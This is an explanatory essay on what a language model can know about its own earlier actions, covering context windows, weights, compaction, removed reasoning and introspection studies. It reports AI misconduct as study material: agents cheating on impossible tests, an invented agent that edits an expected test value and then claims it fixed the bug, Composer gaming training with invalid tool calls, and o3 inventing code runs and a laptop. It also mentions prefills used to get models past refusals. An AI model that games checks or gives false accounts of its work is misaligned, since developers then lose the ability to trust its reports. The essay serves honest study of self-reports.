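# What a language model can know about its own past actions

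## What remains of an action after a language model has taken it

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies first offered these models as chatbots, but now also run them as agents that edit files and execute commands, so people have begun to ask the models what they did. A model will nearly always produce an answer. Whether the answer has any connection to the action depends on how much evidence of the action remains when someone asks, and on whether the model can access that evidence.

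In ordinary use, a language model's action changes nothing lasting inside the model, whereas a person can usually recall what they did yesterday without looking it up, because doing it changed their brain. What remains of the model's action is mostly text, and the copy of the model that is later asked about the action may not have that text in its context.

Developers still ask agents what they did, because an agent's own report is often the first sign of how a job went and sometimes the only one anybody reads. Asking can also bring out things the agent would not otherwise mention. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. The agents cheated in 55 runs, and in all of them they named the shortcut in a final report that Ghosh requested. Sonnet and Opus models accounted for 52 of those runs and had never mentioned the shortcut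 before the report, though in most of the runs they had written no commentary at all. Investigators looking into an incident can treat an agent's answers as leads to check against the logs.

### Text from weights and context

Training sets the model's *weights*, a very large collection of numbers. The training software runs the model over an enormous body of text, and later over scored tasks, and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The weights hold what the model has learned about the world and the habits it has acquired, in a form that nobody can readily inspect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which the weights may hold, though an auditor would struggle to say where.

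*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and has no mechanism for telling them apart. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, working from one body of text. Thousands of instances may run at the same time with identical weights and no information about each other's work.

Instances differ in their *context*, the text a model can read while it produces an answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the messages on both sides, documents, tool descriptions and results, and the answer itself as it grows. Most current Claude models can take in up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Accuracy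 and recall decline as the context fills up, so text in it may have less effect than it should.

To answer, the model runs the context through its weights and arrives at a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one, appends it to the context and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives the equivalent formula for an agent's next action:

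$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here θ is the weights and π_θ is the model, treated as a rule that turns a context into probabilities. The context has three parts: the standing instructions I, what the agent observes at step t, and whatever it has retrieved from stored notes. The action is drawn at random from the resulting distribution. The formula has no term for what the same model did earlier in another conversation. Past actions can enter as text in the observation or the notes, or through θ if training has changed it since.

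Even within one conversation, continuity comes from text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, which means that the developer's software sends the full history with every new message. OpenAI likewise describes appending earlier responses to new requests. Both companies can also manage the history for the developer, but the model still reads its earlier turns as part of its input. Some of those turns may not be its own, since developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, according to Anthropic.

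Some of what happens while a model answers never becomes text. Each layer of the model produces intermediate numbers as it processes the context, and systems typically discard or reset these when the request ends (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*). Written reasoning can disappear too. Many models write out reasoning before they reply, and Anthropic's interface keeps that reasoning in the context of later turns for its newer models but strips it for older ones. An agent may therefore see every step it took but none of the reasoning that preceded them.

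### Acting through tool calls

A language model produces only text, so it cannot change a file by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent combines a model with software that acts on some of the model's output. The developer first describes the available tools to the model, such as one for reading files or running commands. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and inputs. The software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from this longer context, with another request or a final reply.

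An *episode* is one run of this loop, from the starting prompt to the end, whether in training, testing or real use.

When an agent edits a file, the edit happens on a computer outside the model. The model's side of it is two pieces of text, the request and the result. Both go into the context, and the software may also log them. The altered file stays on the disk after the conversation ends.

### Why use leaves the weights as they were

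A language model's weights do not change when it produces text. To change them, someone has to collect episodes, turn them into examples or scores, compute the new weights, and deploy the new version. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says most agents run on fixed weights because doing this continually is costly and complex, and concludes that such agents cannot learn from their own deployment. A provider may still use a conversation in later training, but this takes time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has said that most other providers give users a new model only with a named release every few months.

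Cursor itself is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by the company's engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with it. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which rewards steer the changes to the weights.) In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. A programmer could in principle work with Composer in the morning and, that afternoon, question a version trained on that work.

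An episode affects a model's weights only if the training process uses it. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty, so the engineers began penalizing it for those examples.

Some research systems even train during the episode. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) presents an agent that condenses the session into questions and answers whenever its context reaches a set limit. The agent then trains briefly on them and stores the result in a small set of add-on weights. Context and weights are therefore less separate in such an agent than in the products most people use.

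Agents' "memory" features mostly involve no training. The software saves notes and later puts some of them back into the context. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states as part of its formal definition that memory influences the agent's behaviour through retrieval, while the weights stay the same.

### Three places to look

Traces of an action can remain in the context, in the weights or in records outside the model. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides language models' memory the same way, into the context window, parameters (another word for weights) and external storage.

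The context can preserve the action verbatim, but only for an instance working in that conversation, and only until a person or program shortens the history. The weights preserve something only if the episode went into training, and the change it caused there, its *trace*, is mixed in with changes from a great many other episodes. Outside records, such as logs of tool calls, files of notes, a project's version history and published incident reports, can outlast the conversation and even the model, but they affect an answer only once their contents reach the context. If there is neither training nor a record, the model retains nothing of the action after the conversation ends. Huang and colleagues write that, without ways to record and reuse experience, "every episode leaves the agent unchanged".

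### The rewritten test

Suppose a billing program fails one automated test, and a developer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The test expects an invoice to total 10.13, but the program returns 10.12. The agent reads the code and tries two repairs, running the tests after each, but the test still fails. It then opens the test file, changes the expected figure to 10.12 and runs the tests again. They pass. The agent reports, "I fixed the rounding problem and all tests now pass."

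The case is invented, but two papers describe the behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing tests and expected outputs among the shortcuts open to coding agents. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives changing the tests as an example of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work that the check was meant to measure.

Somebody now asks the model, "Did you change the tests?" The information available to the model depends on when and where the question is asked. Assume that it has to answer at once, without calling a tool, since an agent that first searched the version history would be retrieving a record for itself. The model could answer "No" in any of the five situations below. Whether that would be a lie depends on whether the model has access to the fact, which roughly means that there is a usable channel from the fact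 to the answer.

In the simplest case, the developer asks right after the report, in the same context. The model still has the original instruction, the two failed repairs, the tool call that replaced 10.13 with 10.12, the test results from before and after that edit, and its own claim to have fixed the problem. Depending on the model and the settings, the context may also contain the reasoning behind the edit.

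The second situation arises later in the same session, once the software has replaced the early turns with a summary. Developers do this to keep a long task within the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary itself, and advises developers to supply their own summarising instructions if the default ones omit something a later turn needs. *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, also lists cruder methods, such as deleting tool results and reasoning or keeping only a percentage of the history. If the summary reads "Fixed rounding problem in invoices; all tests pass," the model has only that sentence and the turns that came after it. To the developer this is still the same conversation, but the edit itself is no longer in the model's context. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*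 states that evidence left out in this way can no longer affect the model.

For the third, the developer closes the session and puts the question to a fresh copy the next morning. Each session of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, begins with a new context window. Only instruction files that people write for the project and notes that the agent has written for itself carry over. If neither mentions the edit or the invoice test, the copy has only the question, perhaps some project rules about indentation, and the same weights that produced the edit the day before.

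In the fourth situation, the developer again starts a fresh copy but pastes in the log of the previous day's session, so every line of the edit is back in the context. The text may be almost the same as in the original conversation, which the model would also have had to reread to answer, but it is labelled differently. The tool calls appear as the assistant's own earlier turns in the original conversation, while here they are part of a document the user supplied, and the copy's only evidence of who made them is the log and what the developer says.

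In the last situation, the developer has trained the model on the episode, and a user asks the later version about it in a new conversation without the log. If the scoring depended only on whether the tests passed, the run earned a reward, and training will have made similar edits somewhat more likely. The later version has no more text about the episode than the fresh copy had, but training has changed its weights, which now contain a trace of the edit. It is unclear from the mechanics described so far whether such a trace could ever help the model answer questions about the invoice test, or whether it only makes the model more likely to rewrite another test.

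## What it means for a model to have access to a fact about its own action

A model has *access* to a fact about its own action if the fact can make a difference to the model's answer and the model can use that difference when somebody asks.

We can apply the first condition by comparing two runs of the billing task that differ only in what the agent did. In one run it replaced 10.13 with 10.12 in the test file, and in the other it repaired the rounding code. If the developer asks about the tests in the same conversation, the model answers from a different text in each run, so its answers can differ. A fresh copy without the log answers from the same text in both cases.

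The second condition is there because a difference can affect a model's internal state without affecting its answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found something like this in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They altered the intermediate numbers in a model's layers to push it towards a concept such as "bread", then asked whether it detected an "injected thought". Qwen reported one in up to 54 per cent of coherent trials, depending on the layer, and neither model reported any when nothing had been injected. In trials where the models answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald decoded the middle layers and found that the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed the signal.

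Access can also be partial. When the models did report an injection, they often named the wrong concept, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". On those trials, the models detected something unusual but could not identify it.

Which facts a model can use also depends on its training and on how people ask the question. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, an additional "observer" role for answering questions about what the assistant had done. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer, which shares the assistant's weights, recognised the claim as false. The assistant's answers alone don't show whether training created the ability to report the truth or brought out an ability the assistant already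 had.

Access is different from belief, which here means whatever the model treats as true. A model that has only the summary of the billing session, which omits the edit to the tests, may proceed as though the tests were unchanged. It then has a false belief and no access to the fact that would correct it. A model can also have the edit in its context but misread it, and so hold a false belief despite having access. Belief matters to whether a denial is a lie, but it does not determine whether the model was in a position to know.

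A fluent or even correct answer does not show that a model has access to a fact about its own action. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who told a model that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The model appeared to play along and offered to continue the conversation, though it had no access to it. Another model, when asked whether it remembered the last conversation, replied that it could not. If the first model had then named the right topic within physics, that would have been a lucky guess.

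### Why an unrecorded episode cannot affect the answer

For a fresh copy with no record of the episode, the first condition fails, and it is possible to prove this from the way language models work. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe a language model as a function without memory. With the random draw of tokens written out separately, this becomes

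$$A = f(W, C, U)$$

where A is the answer, W the weights, C the present context, and U the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens.

Let E = 1 if the agent rewrote the test in the earlier episode and E = 0 if it did not. Let S be the situation in which that episode began, including the task, instructions, files and tools. S must also include anything else that could influence both conversations, such as a fault in a tool both use.

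The argument needs two assumptions. Nobody has trained the model on the episode, so W is the same whichever way the run went. And no record of the episode has reached the fresh copy, whose developer would have asked the same question in the same words in either case. Once W and S are fixed, C is then independent of E. The random numbers in U are new, so they have no connection with the earlier run either. For any answer a and any outcome e,

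$$P(a \mid e, W, S) = \sum_c P(a \mid W, c)\,P(c \mid e, W, S) = \sum_c P(a \mid W, c)\,P(c \mid W, S) = P(a \mid W, S)$$

The first step adds up the chance of the answer over every context c that the copy might have in front of it. The second drops e, because the context does not depend on it. The probability of each answer is therefore the same whether or not the agent rewrote the test, which in the notation of information theory is

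$$I(A; E \mid W, S) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the answer and the event, given the weights and the situation. It measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the event for a listener who already knows the model and its task. Here the reduction is zero. A more capable model would do no better, though it might be more likely to realise that it cannot know.

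The weights still carry information about how *likely* the rewrite was. They produced the agent's behaviour in the earlier episode, so W and S together determine the probability that E = 1. Suppose a developer has lost track of which of two models did the job, but knows that one rewrites tests in 60 per cent of runs like this and the other never does. If both models accurately report how often they rewrite tests, the model's answer will help the developer by indicating which of the two it is. The formula holds W fixed, so it leaves out this kind of evidence, which would be the same for every run of the same model on the same task.

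### Thirty rewrites in a hundred runs

Suppose the agent rewrites the test in 30 per cent of its runs of the billing task. For each of 100 runs, a developer asks a fresh copy with no log whether the agent rewrote the test. If the copy always answers "No", it will be right for about 70 runs and wrong for about 30. Other ways of answering do worse unless the copy has a record to work from.

| How the copy answers | Right answers | "Yes" when the agent rewrote the test | "Yes" when it did not |
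| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "No" | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" at random, 30% of the time | 58% | 30% | 30% |
| Always "Yes" | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads a complete log correctly | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the first three rows the last two columns match, so the copy cannot distinguish one run from another. Asking it leaves the developer's uncertainty about any single run unchanged, at about 0.88 bits. Only asking the copy with the log removes that uncertainty.

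The 70 per cent reflects how often the agent leaves the test alone, not what the copy knows. If the agent rewrote the test in only 2 per cent of runs, always denying it would be right 98 per cent of the time but would still give no information about any particular run. So a test of access has to include runs that went differently and check whether the answers differ with them. If the copy knows the rate, the most informative thing it could truthfully say is that it cannot see the run, but that it changes the tests in about 30 per cent of runs like this one.

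Even perfect knowledge of its own tendencies would not help the copy answer more accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses *self-simulation*, in which a model internally works out the response it would give and then answers questions about that response. If a fresh copy could simulate the whole billing run flawlessly, its simulation would rewrite the test 30 per cent of the time, independently of what happened the day before. It would therefore agree with the real run in 58 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), which is worse than always answering "No". Simulation would reliably give the right answer only if the agent always did the same thing in that situation. The copy could then infer what it had done, just as a person who locks the door every evening can infer that they locked it last night.

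In practice, the weakest part of the derivation is probably the assumption about the question, because developers tend to ask about tests when something looks wrong. If they ask after 90 per cent of the runs with a rewrite and only 10 per cent of the runs without one, then the share of runs with a rewrite among those they ask about is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. The question itself is then evidence of a rewrite, and a copy that knew about this pattern would do better to answer "probably". A leading question such as "Why did you change the tests?" reveals even more. A model that admits to a change in reply may only be following the wording, so an investigator needs to ask about runs without a rewrite too in order to learn anything from the answer.

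### The dispute over privileged access

A model can have access, as defined above, through text that anyone could read. *Privileged access* is a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to rely on their expression, their words or a physiological measurement.

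Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs this kind of access for its self-reports to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

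The definition excludes self-reports that a model produces only by imitating people. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attributed this claim to imitation of the way human writers describe their work.

Their positive example concerns *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the software draws that token with probability

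$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is the temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at a high temperature the unlikely ones come up more often. The developer chooses T, and the model does not receive the value as part of its input. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5 it produced a plain fact about the size of elephants and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote something strange about hordes and quivering scents and answered "HIGH".

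The temperature had affected the style of the sentence, the sentence was in the context, and the model drew its conclusion from the style. Comșa and Shanahan consider that causal chain enough. They acknowledged that Gemini's judgement was not always accurate and did not try to measure how often it was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report whether they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation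 or less. They want introspection to give people something they could not get from an outside evaluator, and a model that reads back its own sentence does not do this.

They also tested the temperature case, using two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models because Google no longer offered the originals through its API. In the first study, they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The reports seem to have reflected the style the prompt asked for.

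In the second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared the verdict of the model that had just written each sentence with verdicts from judges that received only the sentence and a description of the prompt. Some of these judges were the same model as the writer, and others were different models. The writer did no better than the other judges, and none of the verdicts were more accurate than chance.

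This result counts against the temperature example even on the looser definition, since a report that is right no more often than a coin toss gives little sign that the temperature influenced it. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because one short sentence may hold too little information for anyone to infer the temperature. A model does have a possible advantage, because it computes the probabilities from which the software draws its words and could in principle notice that it keeps getting unlikely ones. The models in the study showed no sign of doing this, but nobody had trained them to.

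Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and that the model represent its own states as states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and the report would be reliable without any self-monitoring. They also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal numbers. Simple classifiers given only the input matched or outperformed the models, so the original successes did not require privileged access.

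The threshold rule would satisfy both conditions for access, so a model can have access to a fact about its action without introspecting in Singh and colleagues' sense. Access without introspection is enough to answer most questions about what an agent did to a file.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the strongest result in favour of privileged access. It measures AUROC, the chance that a random transcript with the misconduct gets a higher suspicion score than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). The observer, which shares weights with the Qwen model it judges, averaged 0.907 across tests for misconduct such as sycophancy and cheating on code. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But that comparison probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights, since another outside model scored 0.828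 just by reading the transcripts. When the observer reasoned before answering, its lead over that model mostly disappeared.

The observer gained most on two tests that depend on how the model would have answered without some pressure or irrelevant information in the prompt. A transcript does not contain that answer, but the observer has the weights that would have produced it, so a model might plausibly have privileged knowledge of this kind of fact. This does not help a fresh copy report on yesterday's unrecorded run, because the observer had the transcript in its context and the fresh copy does not.

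Whether access counts as privileged also depends on what the outsider can see and do. Aoki and colleagues compare the model with an observer who sees only its input and output texts. Song and colleagues' definition allows the third party any method that takes no more computation than the model's own, including prompting the model and studying the results. Singh and colleagues point out that someone who can sample the model's choices repeatedly may easily estimate a preference that is hidden from someone limited to one conversation.

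### True reports from public evidence

A model's true report about itself may rest on evidence available to anyone. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared how well models' choices were predicted by their own descriptions of themselves and by another model's descriptions of them. When both were written from the same list of 90 observed choices and under the same prompt, the self-descriptions had a fidelity score of 0.781 and the other model's had 0.771, a difference within the margin of error. The self-descriptions had scored 0.904 when the models wrote them without the list and under a different prompt, a result that is easy to mistake for evidence of self-knowledge.

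General knowledge about AI can also produce true reports. A model that reports sometimes changing tests may be repeating what people have written about coding agents. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than when they answered the same questions about AI agents in general.

The public evidence for a particular action is usually the transcript or the log. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model given another model's conversation history would continue as if the history were its own. The model that edited the test, a different model and the developer can all read the line that records the edit equally well. So a model that answers "Yes, I changed the expected total" after reading that line has access to the edit, but not privileged access. If it answers "No" with the same line in its context, missing information does not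 explain the answer.

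## Actions that appear in the current transcript

When a developer asks about the invoice test right after the edit, the whole exchange is still in the model's context. The model can reread the exact text, whereas a person asked about something they did a minute ago has to rely on memory. This is better evidence than a model has in any of the other situations.

Some parts of that text are better evidence than others. The agent's report, "I fixed the rounding problem and all tests now pass," is only a claim, and a model that relies on it will repeat any error in it. The tool call is more reliable because it is the request that the software acted on, and the tool's result usually shows whether the request succeeded. But the call and its result can still omit what changed. If the agent had instead run a script that regenerates the expected figures in every test, and the script had printed only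 "done", the transcript would contain the command but not the changed figure. The model could then answer correctly only if it knew what the script does.

### What was done and why

The agent may have changed the expected total from 10.13 to 10.12 because two repairs had failed and it needed the tests to pass, or because it had concluded that 10.12 was correct. The tool call would be identical in both cases, so a model can tell from the call alone that it changed the test, but not why.

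A model can find its reason for an action in its written reasoning, if that reasoning is still in the context. If the agent wrote "neither repair works, so I'll change the expected value" just before the edit, the model can report that. But written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced an answer. In experiments by Anthropic, models that had received hints left them out of their reasoning, and the models seldom used this unfaithful reasoning to reach their answers. A model could therefore reread all of its reasoning and still give the wrong explanation.

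Without its earlier reasoning, the model can still infer a motive from the order of events. Two failed repairs followed by a change to the test suggest that the agent changed the test to make it pass. The developer could draw the same inference from the log, and it may well be right. But a model tends to write "I changed it because..." whether it is quoting its reasoning or guessing, so the developer can't tell which from the answer.

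### Reasoning removed between turns

With some models, the developer's question causes the software to discard the reasoning. OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which input and output tokens carry over from each step to the next, while reasoning tokens are discarded. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same arrangement for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in 2025.

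Tool calls are an exception. *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's rule that developers who manage the history themselves must include all the reasoning since the last user message when they return the result of a tool call. According to OpenAI's guide, also quoted in the thread, the model does not see reasoning from older turns even if developers send it.

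Under these rules, an agent working on the billing program keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next. When it decides to open the test file, it still has its reasoning about the two failed repairs. Then the developer asks, "Did you change the tests?" This is a new user message, so the model sees the edit without the reasoning that led to it. Anthropic's newer models would still have that reasoning.

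In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports that an early version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When a user pointed out that a supposedly prime number was not prime, it attributed the error to a mistake in copying the number. Transluce proposed several possible causes, including training that rewards correct final answers and the removal of reasoning from earlier turns. Without that reasoning, o3 has no text showing how it arrived at a number, so if a user asks, it may produce an account that merely sounds plausible.

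Removing reasoning between turns can explain only part of what Transluce saw, because it can affect only what the model says in later turns. o3 first claimed to have run code in the same turn that it produced the number, when its reasoning for that turn was still in its context.

The missing reasoning does not fully explain the later answers either. The conversation still showed that the model had been given no tool for running code and had made no tool call. That was enough to support the answer "I didn't run any code", even if the model could not tell where the number came from. Missing text is an even weaker explanation for the claim about a laptop, since a language model never has one. The story resembles Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud, which Comșa and Shanahan attribute to imitation of human writers. A programmer who had given a wrong number might well say they had miscopied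 it from another window.

Deliberate deception is another possible cause. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series, requests beyond its abilities. One prompt contained code and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that models sometimes claim to have done such tasks, and that when a model produces reasoning, the reasoning frequently shows an intention to deceive. Reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, and o3-mini may differ from o3. But if a model writes in its reasoning that it has not done the task and then claims that it has, the false claim isn't caused by missing information.

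Repeating the conversations with the earlier reasoning left in could separate these explanations. If removing that reasoning is the main cause of the later fabrications, they should become much rarer, while the first false claims should stay about as common. If both kinds persist, o3 was probably imitating people or had learned that such claims earn rewards.

### Turns that drop out of a long session

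A session can lose whole messages as well as reasoning, because some software drops them once a conversation gets too long. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, does this without warning at its normal settings, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson from an online course. Ollama removes the oldest messages first, keeping the system prompt where it can, until the rest fits.

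Because the oldest messages are removed first, the developer's original request disappears before the record of the agent's actions. For a while, the model can see that it edited the invoice test but not what the developer had asked for. It could correctly report the edit and be wrong about whether it had permission. Later, the record of the edit is removed too. The model gets no notice that anything is missing, though it might work this out from a conversation that seems to start in the middle.

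A summary at least indicates that there was more, but its value depends on what it leaves out. Let M be everything that remains in the context after the software has shortened it. The edit can now influence the answer only through M, so the formula from the previous section becomes an inequality (with A the answer, E whether the agent rewrote the test, W the weights and S the situation, as before):

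$$I(A; E \mid W, S) \le I(M; E \mid W, S)$$

The answer can't carry more information about the edit than the shortened context M does. If nothing in M depends on the edit, that information is zero, and the model can answer no better than a fresh copy without a log. If M includes the tool call, shortening the context has removed nothing relevant to that question.

Most summaries will fall between these extremes. For the agent that rewrites the test in 30 of 100 runs, suppose the summaries mention 24 of the 30 edits and never report an edit that didn't happen. Of the 76 summaries that don't mention an edit, 6 come from runs with one, so a model that reads such a summary and answers "No" will be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If the summaries mention only 3 of the edits, then 27 of the 97 that don't mention one come from runs with an edit. "No" is then wrong about 28 per cent of the time,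 only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate without a summary.

A model usually can't tell from one summary which of these cases it is in. To be accurate, it should say that the summary doesn't mention a change to the tests, then offer to check the file. Developers could measure how much a summary reduces the model's accuracy by asking it the same question before and after the software shortens the context, both in runs where it edited the tests and in runs where it didn't.

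Work by *sub-agents* can be missing from the transcript even when the software has removed nothing. A sub-agent is another instance that the main agent starts to do part of a job. It has its own context, and often only its final message goes back to the main agent. Suppose the main agent delegates the failing invoice test, and the sub-agent changes the expected figure and replies, "Rounding fixed, all tests pass." The main agent's transcript then contains the assignment and the reply, but not the tool call that changed the figure, which is in the sub-agent's transcript.

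The developer, who started one program and gave it one task, may think a single agent did everything. The main agent can truthfully report what it delegated and what it got back, but a flat "No, the tests are unchanged" would go beyond what it can see, just as it would after a bad summary. The gap is also harder to find with sub-agents, because the main agent's transcript runs unbroken from the first message to the last.

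### Telling supplied words from self-generated ones

Models sometimes misdescribe or flatly deny something that is plainly in their context. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested a very simple version of this problem in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, where a model has to say whether it came up with a word itself or got it from the user.

The design comes from psychology, where *reality monitoring* means distinguishing what one has perceived from what one has imagined. The model received pairs of words. Half the pairs were complete, and the model had to copy the second word. The other half had a blank, and the model had to invent the second word. It then had to judge whether the second word was "external" (given) or "internal" (invented). The model can't tell from the speaker labels, because the second word appears in its own turn either way. It has to check the user's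 message for a blank.

Ranjan and colleagues ran the test on six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In the immediate test, the model judged each word in the same reply or a couple of turns later. All six models recognised every word they had generated.

That perfect score partly reflects a habit of answering "internal". When the steps were spread over several turns, the smallest Gemma model correctly classified only 47.9 per cent of the supplied words and labelled the rest as its own. Some of these errors began when a model failed to copy the supplied word and wrote a different one. The right answer is then unclear, since the written word was the model's own. But even for words it had copied correctly, the smallest model was right only 53.5 per cent of the time.

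In the delayed test, each model first went through all 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to classify the second as self-generated or supplied. Accuracy fell to 47.6 per cent for self-generated words and 66.4 per cent for supplied ones. In half of the runs, the models received feedback after each answer. The table restates the results as the share of words that the models classified as self-generated.

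| Delayed test | Claimed as its own when the model generated it | Claimed as its own when the user supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 43.5% |
| All runs | 47.6% | 33.6% |

The gap between the two columns, which measures how well the models distinguished their own words from supplied ones, is about 15 percentage points without feedback and 13 with it. On average, feedback made the models more likely to claim a word as their own but no better at identifying which words were theirs. The higher accuracy on supplied words is also weaker evidence of this ability than it seems, because a model that answers "external" most of the time will be right about most supplied words.

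Ranjan and colleagues separate the two effects with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of self-generated words that the model labels "internal", F is the share of supplied words that it gives that label, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, however often it answers "internal". At a d′ of 2, a model with no bias toward either answer would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Without feedback, most of the models were close to 0, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 in the shorter version and 1.62 in the longer one, so it probably accounts for most of the 15-point gap.

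The models' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes. Within a run, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on a six-point scale.

This is a failure to use the text only if the early turns were still there. In principle they were, because Ranjan and colleagues kept everything in one growing conversation. But the models ran in Ollama with its default context length, which the paper does not give. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the machine's graphics memory. Ten short word pairs and ten questions should fit even in 4,000 tokens, but twenty of each, with several sentences of feedback attached to every message, might not. Ollama would then have dropped the earliest pairs without warning.

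Dropped messages may therefore explain some of the errors in the longest runs. They probably don't explain the errors in the short runs without feedback, where most models already did little better than guessing. In those runs, the blank was most likely still in the context and the models failed to use it.

These results are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would make the same mistake. The six models are older and much smaller than those that companies now run as coding agents, and even among these six, Llama 3.3 70B did far better than the rest. Llama 4 has more parameters in total but performed about as well as the smaller models, so total size alone doesn't explain Llama 3.3 70B's lead. Ranjan and colleagues point out that Llama 4 uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and suggest that this smaller number is what matters. But the sample includes only two model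 families, so differences in training could explain the pattern just as well.

The task also differs from most questions about an agent's conduct. A word pair is one of many near-identical items, and the only clue to its origin is a blank several turns back. The edit to the invoice test, by contrast, is a distinctive event with its own tool call. A large model would probably find that edit easily in a short session but might have more trouble in a session with hundreds of similar edits, some of them made by the developer.

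### Words that the model did not write

A transcript can also contain actions the model never took, because developers can write or alter assistant turns. Some interfaces allow a *prefill*, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. People use prefills to get a model past a refusal.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell when someone else has written their reply. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct in that they had not chosen the word.

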